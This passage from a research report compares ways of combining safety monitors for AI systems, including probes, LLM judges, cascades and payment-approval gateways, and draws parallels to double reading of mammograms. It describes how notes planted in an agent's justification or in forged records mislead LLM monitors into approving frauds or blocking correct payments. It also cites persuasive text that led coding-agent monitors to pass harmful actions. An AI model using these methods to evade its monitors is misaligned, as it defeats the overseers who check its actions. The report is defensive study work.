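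The next table compares the rules on two kinds of hazard, with thresholds that give every rule the same 1% false alarm rate.

| Rule | Detection rate if the hazard raises all three scores by 2 | Detection rate if it raises one score by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 56% | 90% |
| Two votes out of three | 74% | 11% |
| Mean | 87% | 49% |

One monitor alone would catch 37% of the first kind. The mean of the scores works best when every monitor gives the hazard a somewhat high suspicion score, and the maximum works best when only one monitor can detect it, as with the objects visible to a single camera in the experiment of Chang and colleagues.

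The same choice arises inside a single probe, which may score each token (a word or part of a word) separately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* looks for requests for help with cyberattacks in long inputs, where the harmful passage can be short. Averaging over the whole input dilutes the signal, so some of the paper's probes take the highest token score instead. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) looks for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Averaging generally worked better there, probably because the judgement often depends on the whole conversation.

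A compromise is to average the scores over a short run of tokens and take the highest average. The Gemini researchers used runs of ten tokens in the probe they selected. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also averages over neighbouring tokens when training its probes, so that one unusually high score can't cause an entire exchange to be flagged.

### Different monitors against copies of one

Koran and colleagues (2026) made twelve monitors by prompting and fine-tuning language models, averaged their scores and measured detection at low false alarm rates. The best trio of different monitors improved detection over a single monitor by 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor did. Copies can help a little, because a language model may score the same case differently from one run to the next. But if the monitor consistently underrates a certain hazard, running it again won't correct that.

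How much averaging helps depends on the correlation between the monitors' scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has correlation r, the mean of n scores has a standard deviation of

√[(1 + (n − 1)r)/n].

The term under the square root is one divided by Kohli's effective number of votes. In the example above, three independent monitors raised the detection rate from 37% to 87%. If their scores have a correlation of 0.6, the three monitors are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and the detection rate rises only to 50%. If their scores are perfectly correlated, it stays at 37%.

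Low correlation isn't enough, since a monitor that gives random scores is uncorrelated with everything and only adds noise to the mean. Twelve monitors can form 220 trios, so if a researcher uses the same cases to choose the best trio and to measure it, some of its lead will be luck.

Apollo Research found the same pattern in its severity ratings. Averaging different models consistently beat averaging repeated runs of one model, and two cheap models often beat one run of an expensive model. Models from the same company made strongly correlated errors, with correlations of up to 0.78 among Anthropic's Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Every winning group combined models from different companies.

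The improvement over the best single model was small, though. The rank correlation with Apollo's reference scores rose from 0.90 to 0.91 for the best pair and 0.92 for the best trio. Apollo selected and tested these groups on the same sessions, so these gains are upper bounds. The reference scores came from a panel of AI models, so any bias the panel shares with the monitors would count as accuracy.

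### Moving the threshold instead of changing the rule

Adding a weak monitor can be worse than adjusting a good one. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested several ways of combining monitors on the same 1,000 messages, half of them attacks. The monitors were a set of fixed rules, a behaviour check and a language model. Requiring the monitors to agree discarded most of the language model's detections, because the fixed rules missed every attack of medium or high difficulty.

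The language model Gemma 4 alone caught 419 of the 500 attacks and raised 57 false alarms. Acting on any monitor's alarm added 27 false alarms. In a cascade, only the most precise fixed rules could raise an alarm by themselves, and Gemma 4 decided everything else. The cascade caught as many attacks and raised as many false alarms as Gemma 4 alone, with 89 fewer calls to the language model.

With a weaker language model, Qwen3, the any-alarm rule caught 55% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 11.6%. Adjusting Qwen3's own threshold worked better, raising its detection rate on held-out messages from 40% to 69% while its false alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. The two results come from different sets of messages, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. When an experiment leaves every monitor at its default threshold, researchers can credit a combining rule with a gain that a better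 threshold alone would have produced.

### Spending a budget on monitors and interventions

Running more monitors leaves less money for acting on what they find. In *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*, Hua, Baskerville and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between running monitors and intervening, and their solution is a cascade.

In a made-up example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are hazards, and the budget pays for 20 human reviews. The first monitor is nearly free, and each call to the second costs a twentieth as much as a human review.

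| First monitor's score | Outputs | Hazards among them | What the cascade does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 890 | 2 | Lets them pass |
| Middle | 100 | 10 | Calls the second monitor |
| High | 10 | 8 | Sends them to review |

Without the second monitor, the operator could spend all 20 reviews on the 10 high-scoring outputs and 10 of the middle ones, which would find about 9 hazards. Running the second monitor on all 1,000 outputs would take the place of 50 reviews. Running it only on the middle band takes the place of 5, which leaves 15. The operator uses these to review the 10 high-scoring outputs and the 5 middle ones that the second monitor scores as most suspicious. If 4 of those 5 are hazards, the system catches 12 in total.

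In the final step, the system follows the Neyman-Pearson lemma and sends the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios for review. It calculates each ratio from all the scores available for that output, so an output with a middling first score and a very high second one can be reviewed before one that has only a high first score. The edges of the middle band depend on the prices. If a second call cost a fifth of a review, checking the middle band would use up the whole budget and leave nothing for reviews.

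In a test on code review, Hua and colleagues achieved more than twice the detection rate of a naive baseline with the same budget. They also found that two monitors together could outperform either one alone.

### Which cases deserve a second monitor

McKenzie and colleagues scored every conversation with a probe and sent those with scores nearest the median to a language model. For these conversations, they tried taking the higher of the two scores, using only the language model's, and averaging the two. Averaging worked most consistently. With one language model, sending it only the 40% of conversations nearest the median worked as well as having it judge all of them without the probe. The combined system didn't outperform the strongest language model, but it came close with a fraction of the compute.

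Half of the conversations in these tests were high-stakes, so it made sense to look for doubtful cases near the median. If only one case in 1,000 is a hazard, the median case will usually be clearly harmless, and a band around it would waste most of the calls. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this selection method for a deployed system. The Gemini cascade, which used two fixed thresholds, called a language model on about 8% of inputs and had a lower error rate than the language model alone, although the margin of error was wide.

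Even a truly doubtful case may not justify a second call, and a second call may help when the first monitor is confident. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A probe correctly rated a radiology note low-stakes, but a rule based on uncertainty sent the note to a language model, which wrongly rated it high-stakes. The probe also confidently rated a conversation about damaging someone's car low-stakes. The uncertainty rule did not send that conversation to the language model, which would have corrected the mistake.

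Pona and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict how much the language model's score would improve on the first probe's. When the system could consult a strong language model on up to 35% of inputs, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most uncertain cases. With a weak language model, the advantage was 6.6 points. The weak model was worse than the probe on average, so a system that had to use its whole budget replaced good scores with bad ones. The method stopped consulting the language model at about 35% of inputs, even when the budget allowed 80%. Averaging the two scores limits the damage from a bad score from the language model, but it also halves the benefit of a good one.

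Pona and colleagues also measured how often a threshold chosen in the ordinary way fails on new data. In each trial, they chose a threshold that reached 80% accuracy on one sample and tested it on another. Accuracy on the second sample fell below 80% in 43.6% of trials. A stricter statistical test cut this to 5.6%, but in about a third of trials no threshold passed the test.

The first stage of a cascade can use more compute than the second. In one version of Anthropic's system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which saw a tenth of the traffic. Together they used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second on everything, and the first accounted for roughly three-quarters of that. The final version uses a probe as its first stage and averages the scores of a probe and a separate classifier in the second. According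 to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

### One score now or more evidence later

All these systems judge a piece of text once. A monitor can also follow a model's output as it is generated and decide at each step whether to stop the model. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this. The simple method raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold, which amounts to an any-alarm rule over time. The other estimates how much more probable the whole history of scores is if the output is bad than if it is good.

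Schirmer and colleagues chose the fixed threshold from n harmless examples. To keep the average false alarm rate at or below ε, they took the highest threshold for which

(number of false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% requires at least 99 harmless examples, even if none of them triggers a false alarm, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the sample, which an attacker may be able to prevent.

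They tested both methods on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful conversations. The simple threshold was competitive overall. On the mathematics problems, the accumulating monitors caught more wrong solutions but raised their alarms much later than the simple threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through, on average. One accumulating monitor also exceeded its false alarm limit in some of these tests. The simple threshold caught the most harmful outputs in one collection of conversations, and an accumulating monitor caught the most in the other.

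CUSUM, a change-detection method that keeps a running total of evidence, benefits from waiting because each reading adds new evidence. In this experiment, each score already reflected everything the model had written so far, so adding up successive scores partly counted the same evidence again, which may be why waiting helped so little. An operator whose monitor rereads the whole record at every step should probably act on the first score past a calibrated threshold, unless a test on similar cases shows that adding up scores catches enough extra hazards to justify the delay.

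The difference in delay may be smaller than it looks, because Schirmer and colleagues averaged each method's delay over only the bad outputs it caught. If the accumulating monitors caught extra cases that became suspicious only near the end, those cases would raise their average delay even if the monitors were no slower on the rest. The quality of the score also mattered a lot. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using a separate model's scores caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while those using Mistral's own confidence caught about half.

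### Teams in which any agent could raise the alarm

When AI agents work as a team, each can act as a monitor of the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this makes a team safer. In one task, a manager and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a level that made this impossible, so they had to choose between the two.

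With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, programs written by a team of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. Any agent on a team could have tested the finished program and reported the missed patients, much as any monitor can raise the alarm under an any-alarm rule. But agents in teams ran such tests less often than single agents and were less likely to fix the problems they found, and these differences accounted for most of the gap.

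Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised detection by about 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points, and using both was the most reliable arrangement across models. The specification alone helped less, apparently by making the agents more cautious rather than by increasing testing.

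The safety lead and specification also worked best in a second task, building a news recommender, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. Srinivasan and colleagues measured the quality of finished programs, not alarms about hazardous cases. A more cautious sepsis program also treats more patients who don't need treatment. Their results are still evidence against assuming that nine possible reporters have the same detection rate as nine independent monitors.

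### Constructed cases and unpriced delay

In many of these experiments, the proportion of hazardous cases is far higher than it would be in practice. At a false alarm rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 in 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 real alarms and 999 false ones.

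Overall ranking scores can hide this problem, because they include performance at false alarm rates no operator would accept. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier tests on four sets of agent tasks in which a monitor could rank cases well but still fail to give useful early alarms at a low false alarm rate.

The failures in these experiments are often artificial. Apollo Research inserted failures into real coding sessions, so the mix of failures reflects its choices. Only 45 of the 2,904 sessions had the highest severity. Three monitors that make different mistakes on inserted failures may make the same mistakes on natural ones.

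Few of the experiments quantified the effect of delay. Apollo Research had its models grade whole sessions after they ended. The two fastest of the strong models had median times of about 20 and 36 seconds, although the lab isn't fully confident in its timings. If a system held a command until both had answered, it would usually wait at least half a minute. A system that uses the maximum score can raise an alarm as soon as one high score arrives, but one that uses the mean generally needs every score. However, if two of three monitors have given ratings of 10 and 9 and the threshold is 5, even a rating of 1 from the third would leave the mean above the threshold, so the system can act without waiting for it.

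## An experiment with AI monitors that approve payments

When every monitor reads the same text, one misleading passage can affect them all. Zanolini tested monitors that check an action against different records. In the experiment, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice, and twelve monitors each decide whether the payment is correct before any money moves.

Zanolini built twelve monitors by pairing each of four small language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with each of three records: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal. Each monitor receives the user's request, the proposed payment, the agent's written justification and its one record. It compares the payment's payee, account, amount and reference with that record, then approves or refuses. An unreadable answer counts as a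 refusal.

The attacker uses forged records and planted notes. A forged record misleads only the four monitors that read it. A note planted in a record reaches the same four, but a note in the agent's justification reaches all twelve. Some attacks aim to get a fraud approved, and others to get a correct payment refused. Without forged records or planted notes, no monitor approved any of 20 frauds, and each refused at most three of 20 correct payments.

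### Safe rules and live rules

A rule for approving payments is safe if it has no misses, meaning that no bad payment runs, and live if it has no false alarms, meaning that it blocks no correct payment. Both are guarantees against a stated set of failures, so a rule with low error rates may still lack both.

Requiring every monitor to approve is safe as long as at least one can't be fooled into approving, but a single wrong refusal blocks a correct payment. *Interchain Timestamping for Mesh Security* (2023) proves a similar result for blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. If several blockchains process each transaction in turn, the combined system is safe if at least one is safe, but live only if all are live.

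Requiring *k* approvals from *n* monitors gives up some safety to gain liveness. Suppose an attacker can fool at most *a* monitors into approving and at most *r* into refusing. The rule is safe if *k* is greater than *a*, and live if *k* is at most *n* − *r*, so a suitable *k* exists only if *a* + *r* is less than *n*. If the attacker can fool any two of five monitors in either direction, the only suitable *k* is three, a majority. If the attacker can fool only one into approving but three into refusing, the only suitable *k* is two, and a majority rule would let the attacker block correct payments.

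### Why wrong approvals and wrong refusals need separate lists

A count treats every group of four monitors alike, but four monitors that all read the same invoice can all be fooled if it is forged. Researchers in distributed computing, which studies systems made of many cooperating computers, instead list the sets of components that may fail together. For computers that must agree despite arbitrary faults, *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) gives Malkhi and Reiter's condition that no three of the listed sets together contain every computer. A weaker condition is enough for payment checks, because each payment has a correct verdict and every monitor sees the same payment. A safe and live rule exists if no two listed sets together contain every monitor.

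Zanolini first tried this in a pilot study of 54 attacks, each used for both goals, with one list of monitors per attack. A monitor went on an attack's list if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of 20 payments. Two of the lists together contained all twelve monitors, which seemed to mean that no rule could be both safe and live.

But in both sets, notes had led the monitors to refuse correct payments. Either attack could block a correct payment, but neither could get a fraud approved, and the rule only had to cope with one attack at a time. The hard part is telling a fraud that some monitors wrongly approve from a correct payment that others wrongly refuse. Zanolini therefore made one list for wrong approvals and another for wrong refusals. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) had made a similar distinction. In its model, some of the faulty computers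 try to corrupt the result, but won't stop the system from working if that attempt fails.

Suppose one list gives the sets of monitors that could be fooled into approving, and another gives the sets that could be fooled into refusing. A safe and live rule exists unless a set from the first list and a set from the second together contain every monitor. Zanolini calls this the cross-cover condition and credits *Interchain Timestamping for Mesh Security* with proving that it is necessary.

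### A pool of three monitors

Suppose one language model reads the invoice, another reads the portal, and a rule engine checks the accounting record. A rule engine is a program that compares the fields by fixed rules, so a planted note can't change its result, but a forged record still can.

| Situation | Invoice model | Portal model | Rule engine | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment, and a note persuades both models to refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Approves | Pay |
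| Fraud that matches a forged accounting record | Refuses | Refuses | Approves | Block |

The monitors give the same verdicts in both situations, so no rule for combining them can make the right decision in both. The two models are fooled into refusing in one situation and the rule engine is fooled into approving in the other, so every monitor is fooled in one of them. The two attacks don't have to happen on the same payment, because the designer has to choose the rule before knowing which situation will arise.

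If a second rule engine replaces the model that reads the portal, a note can mislead only the invoice model. Requiring two approvals is then safe and live against an attacker who can either forge one record or plant one note, because the attacker can remove at most one approval from a correct payment or add at most one to a fraudulent payment.

A vote may not be able to express a safe and live rule even when one exists. Suppose there are four monitors, one for each pairing of two models with two records. Forging a record fools both monitors that read it into approving, and a note makes both monitors that run one of the models refuse. A fraud can then get two approvals from monitors that read the same record, while a correct payment gets only two, from monitors that read different records. Any threshold low enough to let the correct payment through also lets the fraud through.

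Weighting the votes doesn't help, because no set of weights can both stop the frauds and let correct payments through. Stopping frauds requires each pair of monitors that shares a record to have a combined weight below the threshold, so the total weight of all four monitors must be less than twice the threshold. Letting correct payments through requires each pair that shares a model to reach the threshold, so the total must be at least twice the threshold. But a rule that requires approvals from monitors that read two different records makes the right decision each time.

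### Counting records instead of votes

Zanolini then tested the idea of two lists in a second study with new payments and new attacks. Zanolini pre-registered the predictions and the criteria for success before running any model.

As predicted, wrong approvals spread only among monitors that read the same record. In 99.9% of 3,120 fraud cases, no two monitors that read different records both approved the payment. Notes in the justification did not reliably get any model to approve frauds. Notes planted in a record had worked better in the pilot, where one model approved 48% of frauds, but they affected only the monitors that read that record.

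Wrong refusals spread across records because every monitor reads the justification. Zanolini tested 38 notes, each aimed at one or two of the models. All 38 made Ministral refuse at least half of the correct payments, whichever model they were aimed at. Seventeen of the notes had the same effect on Qwen, nine on Llama, and none on Gemma, the smallest model.

These patterns explain why counting approvals works badly here. A forged record can produce four wrong approvals, so a safe rule has to require at least five. But the most effective notes left only two to four monitors approving a correct payment, so this rule would block it. The next table compares the rules on attacks that Zanolini had not used to choose their settings.

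| Rule | Frauds paid | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve approve | 0% | 99.3% |
| Majority (seven of twelve) | 0% | 57.1% |
| Five of twelve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Best weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvals from two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The weighted vote uses Nitzan and Paroush's log-odds weights and was the best counting rule that Zanolini tested. The two-record rule needs no fitted weights, and at the same level of safety it blocked 6.5 percentage points fewer correct payments than the weighted vote (plausible range 3.3 to 9.8 points).

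The size of the advantage depends on the attacks. Zanolini fitted the rules without the notes aimed at one model, then tested them on those notes. The advantage in these tests was between 3.6 and 5.3 points, and three of the four results fell short of the five points Zanolini had set as a worthwhile improvement. The blocking rates come from tests in which attackers targeted nearly every payment, so they don't predict how often a company would block ordinary payments.

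Also requiring the approvers of a payment to run at least two different models made the results worse, blocking 5.2% of correct payments. This is probably because, for some notes, only Gemma approved the payment, and it did so on all three records. Mixing models from different companies helped in Apollo Research's experiment, but those models all rated the same sessions, so they could not correct one another's errors by reading different evidence.

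*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) offers theoretical support for giving reviewers separate evidence. If three of five reviewers rely on the same faulty data and three approvals are enough, one fault can get a bad action approved. Adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required can never increase the number of faults needed to approve a bad action. Three different models still depend on a single piece of evidence if they all read the same corrupted record.

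Under the two-record rule, if a forged record fools its readers, one mistaken approval from a reader of another record is enough to let the fraud through. Zanolini also tested a stricter rule that requires, for each record, at least two approvals from monitors that did not read it. This rule let no fraud through but blocked 13.2% of correct payments, far more than Zanolini had predicted.

### The worst-case test that failed

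Zanolini had also predicted, incorrectly, that the twelve monitors would satisfy the cross-cover condition. One planted note led ten monitors to refuse at least half of the correct payments. The other two, Qwen and Gemma, both read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make both approve a fraud. Therefore, no rule for these twelve monitors is both safe and live against every attack in the study. Zanolini had agreed in advance to report this outcome as a negative result, and did so.

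The failure affects the guarantee more than everyday performance. The list treats a monitor that wrongly refuses half of the payments as if it refused them all. Under this note, several of the ten monitors refused only 50% to 65% of correct payments, so one of them would often give the approval that the two-record rule needed. When Zanolini looked for the most damaging attack against each rule and tested it on other payments, the two-record rule blocked 10% of correct payments, the weighted vote blocked 60%, and the majority rule blocked all of them.

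Zanolini had planned a second test with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that checks the accounting record. Under the note that broke the cross-cover condition, Qwen and Gemma still approved from the invoice and the rule engine approved from the accounting record, so the payment had approvals from two records and could run. The thirteen monitors satisfied the condition on every measured attack. The two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best counting rule blocked 5.8%.

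A single rule engine isn't enough against an attacker who can persuade every language model and forge the accounting record for the same payment. If the attacker can forge b records, a guarantee requires 2b + 1 monitors that notes can't persuade, each reading an independent record. For one forged record, that means three rule engines, two of which would still approve a correct payment.

Zanolini concedes that if all three records were structured tables, three rule engines could do this job without language models. But the invoice is an e-mail and the portal is a web page, so even finding the amount takes some reading. A rule engine also can't evaluate a contract clause, or detect that a payment is a duplicate when it matches every record.

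Another defence is to hide the agent's justification from the monitors. When Zanolini did this, the share of correct payments refused stayed within five percentage points of its level without an attack. This blocks only one route of attack, because monitors that read a record still see any notes planted in it.

### Results for frontier models

Zanolini also gave 340 cases from the pilot to larger models, without pre-registering this test. Three of them, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, are closed models, available only through their developers' services. These three gave wrong verdicts only when someone had forged the record they were reading, except that a note planted in the portal made Gemini refuse one correct payment out of 47.

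DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model with publicly available weights, was much easier to persuade. Notes in the justification made it refuse 45% of correct payments, compared with 87% for Ministral, 29% for Qwen, 15% for Llama and 8% for Gemma. None of these notes made DeepSeek approve a fraud. Notes planted in a record made it approve 22 of 52 frauds, but only when it read that record.

In a smaller test, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced its wrong refusals due to notes in the justification from 14 of 39 to none. But the number of frauds it approved because of notes in a record rose from 4 of 15 to all 15.

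Most of the notes were not aimed at the closed models, which may have made those models look harder to persuade than they are. Zanolini therefore tested Opus with notes aimed at it, and in the main test none of 640 verdicts was wrong. That puts the success rate of those notes at about 1% at most, but someone with more time or a better method might succeed.

Opus was also unusually cautious. It refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, even though it had found that every field matched. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek refused none of them. A two-record rule can still approve a payment that Opus refuses if the other two records look normal, but a rule that requires every monitor to approve would block 30% of these payments.

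With six monitors made from Opus and Astra, neither the two-record rule nor a majority rule made any errors. When DeepSeek alone read the three records, every safe rule blocked at least 34.5% of correct payments. The two-record rule is therefore most useful when planted notes can mislead some of the monitors but not all. If no monitor obeys planted notes, an ordinary vote may work just as well.

### Deadlines and silent monitors

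The payment waits at a gateway, a program that releases it as soon as the approvals satisfy the rule. If too few approvals arrive before the deadline, the gateway refuses the payment. Later verdicts can't reverse either decision. The gateway doesn't need to read refusals, so a monitor that crashes or takes too long has the same effect as one that refuses.

A monitor that returns no verdict by the deadline can block a correct payment. Suppose three monitors each read a different record, and each independently misses the deadline for 5% of correct payments. Requiring all three approvals would block 14.3% of those payments, while requiring any two would block about 0.7%. A longer deadline would block fewer correct payments but make some suppliers wait longer. Every monitor in Zanolini's main studies eventually returned a verdict, so the experiment doesn't measure how many correct payments a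 real deadline would block.

A refusal is also weaker evidence than an approval. If the list of wrong approvals is complete, a safe rule releases only correct payments. But one note led ten monitors to refuse correct payments, so even ten refusals may not mean a payment is fraudulent. Zanolini recommends sending a payment to a person when it lacks approvals from two records. In the experiment, such payments count as blocked, although a person might approve them later.

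### Other tasks and the supply of independent records

Zanolini worked alone and used invented suppliers. The records were designed to be independent, and the facts were ones a monitor could check. The tests also assumed that the payment request was legitimate. If a criminal takes over an employee's account and requests a payment that matches every record, all the monitors may correctly report a match. An attacker who forges two of the records can also defeat the two-record rule.

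The two-record rule is safe only if no single note can persuade readers of different records to approve the same bad action. That held for payments, but it may not hold for judgements about code. Zanolini cites research by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which persuasive text led monitors of coding agents to let harmful actions pass, including monitors the researchers had not targeted.

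Payment tasks provide more support for the rule. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on payment documents, one of which contained a planted note. When a model read all the documents together and the system trusted its answer, four of the five models sent fraudulent payments in 72% to 100% of attacks. When the models read five documents separately and the system compared their answers, the system sent no fraudulent payments and usually still made the correct one. With only three documents and a requirement that all agree, the system stopped the payment instead.

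Giving each monitor its own record may also help ensure that the evidence is used. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the run's record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They conclude that independent judges reading this unused evidence could have caught many of the failures, but they did not test such judges.

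Many real decisions lack enough independent records. Pandey and colleagues examined 450 software packages and counted the independent sources confirming where each came from. About 16% seemed to have three, but two of the three always depended on the code-hosting service GitHub, so no package had more than two. They also checked nearly 71,000 people and organisations on sanctions lists. Roughly three-quarters of the listings rested on a single authority, so a monitor would have had no second independent record to confirm them.

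## Screening records and trials in which two readers judge each mammogram

Zanolini tested monitors on invented payments. Breast screening records cover real hazards on a far larger scale. In many European programmes, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and researchers can follow the women for years to see who develops cancer. A reader who sees something suspicious raises the alarm by asking to recall the woman for further tests.

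### Three ways to settle a disagreement

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* and found that the two readers in England disagree about roughly 3.4% of women. The simplest way to settle a disagreement is the any-alarm rule, which is to recall the woman if either reader asks for it. The other two ways are consensus, in which the two readers or a small group discuss the case and decide together, and arbitration by a third reader.

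Arbitration differs slightly from the majority vote in the earlier three-monitor example because arbitrators often see the first two opinions. Of 46 English centres, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group of two or more. Researchers commonly call both arrangements arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, so the arbitrators can overrule two alarms.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screenings in a region in the south of the Netherlands that uses the any-alarm rule. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader's 612 additional recalls found 82 more cancers. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first reader found. Coolen and colleagues caution that the first reader might have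 judged differently without a second reader as a safety net, so these figures may not show what a reader working alone would do.

### What arbitration achieved in England

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) examined a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. All the centres arbitrated disagreements between readers. The table compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the first reader had decided alone, or if one reader's decision to recall a woman had been enough.

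| Rule | Women recalled | Share of all women | Known cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 38,295 | 4.76% | 6,428 |
| Either reader | 49,857 | 6.19% | 7,055 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% | 7,055 |

Arbitration led to fewer recalls than the first reader alone would have made, and it found 627 cancers that only the second reader had flagged. It also led to a third fewer recalls than the any-alarm rule would have. The table can't show how many cancers arbitration missed, because doctors investigated only the women who were still recalled after it. If arbitrators dismissed a woman who had cancer, the table leaves her cancer out, so arbitration appears to have found every cancer that the any-alarm rule would have found.

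Arbitration dismissed 16,994 women whom at least one reader had wanted to recall. If one in 100 of them had cancer, arbitration missed about 170 cancers. The first reader would already have flagged some of them, so the net gain over a single reader may be smaller than 627 cancers. The reduction in recalls is the same however many cancers arbitration missed.

The 627 cancers were also less dangerous on average. The invasive ones had a mean size of 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm for those the first reader flagged, and were likely to be lower grade. About 31% of the 627 were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the others. Finding these cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Finding such harmless cancers is called overdiagnosis, and treating them is called overtreatment. Madden Yee reports in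 *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues called for follow-up data to weigh the two possibilities.

### The cancers that arbitration dismisses

The Dutch any-alarm rule makes it possible to count the cancers that arbitration would dismiss. Doctors investigated every woman whom either reader flagged, so they knew which disputed recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. A third radiologist later arbitrated the disagreements from 84,927 screenings, without affecting anyone's care. In some of these screenings, the second reader was blinded to the first reader's verdict.

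Interval cancers count as misses in the next table's detection rates. These are cancers found after a negative screening and before the next screening.

| Second reader | Disagreements | Women recalled | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Recall if either asks | 3.4% | 83.2% |
| Blinded | Third reader decides | 2.2% | 76.0% |
| Not blinded | Recall if either asks | 2.8% | 76.0% |
| Not blinded | Third reader decides | 2.3% | 72.7% |

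With blinded readers, arbitration would have dismissed about 500 recalls. Roughly 30 of the women recalled in those cases had cancer, so arbitration would have prevented about 16 false alarms for each cancer it missed.

The English and Dutch results are compatible. The English records include the cancers found in women whom arbitrators recalled, while the Dutch records also include cancers in women whom an arbitrator would not have recalled. In England, those cancers would be found later, either as interval cancers or at the next screening three years later.

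Researchers can also overlook this loss if they consider only the number of cancers found per 1,000 women. In the Dutch data, arbitration lowered that number from 7.5 to 6.8, which was not a statistically significant difference, but the same missed cancers produced a significant fall in the detection rate.

Cooper and colleagues point out that the Dutch arbitration was done in retrospect, not in clinical practice. An arbitrator whose decision has no consequences may be more or less willing to dismiss cases than one responsible for a patient. The figure of 16 false alarms per missed cancer is therefore only a rough guide to what arbitration would do elsewhere.

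A more selective rule may avoid most of the loss. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, considered arbitrating only those disagreements in which the reader who wanted a recall had low suspicion (BI-RADS 0). This category is for findings that need more tests before they can be classified, and in Dutch screening about 7% of them are cancer. Arbitrating these cases lowered recalls without lowering the detection rate. Under this rule, a reader who strongly suspects cancer can recall a woman without the other reader's agreement, much as a high enough score from one AI monitor can be accepted without confirmation.

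### Readers who make the same mistakes

Arbitration helps only if the readers disagree when one of them is wrong. In Cooper and colleagues' data, even blinded readers seem to share many false alarms. When the first reader recalled a woman, a blinded second reader agreed 61% of the time, yet only about 16% of the first reader's recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. Even if the second reader flagged every one of those cancers, they must also have flagged more than half of the women whom the first reader recalled but who were not diagnosed with cancer. If the readers' false alarms had been independent, the second reader would have flagged only about 4% of those women.

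This probably happens because harmless lumps and shadows look suspicious to both readers. A centre that arbitrates only disagreements recalls these women without a further check.

Letting the second reader see the first verdict makes this worse. Among women attending their first screening, the second reader agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time when not blinded and 69.8% when blinded. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, whether blinded or not. English second readers therefore seem to be swayed by a colleague's decision to recall a woman, but not by a decision not to recall her. In the Netherlands, blinded reading found a larger share of cancers, so second readers there may also have been swayed by decisions not to recall.

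English centres recalled 3.96% of women after arbitration when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's verdict and 4.16% when not, with no clear difference in cancers found. Blinding can't account for the whole difference in recall, because the first reader, who judged before there was any second verdict to see, also recalled fewer women at the blinded readings. The centres that used blinding probably differed in other ways.

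### An AI system as the second reader

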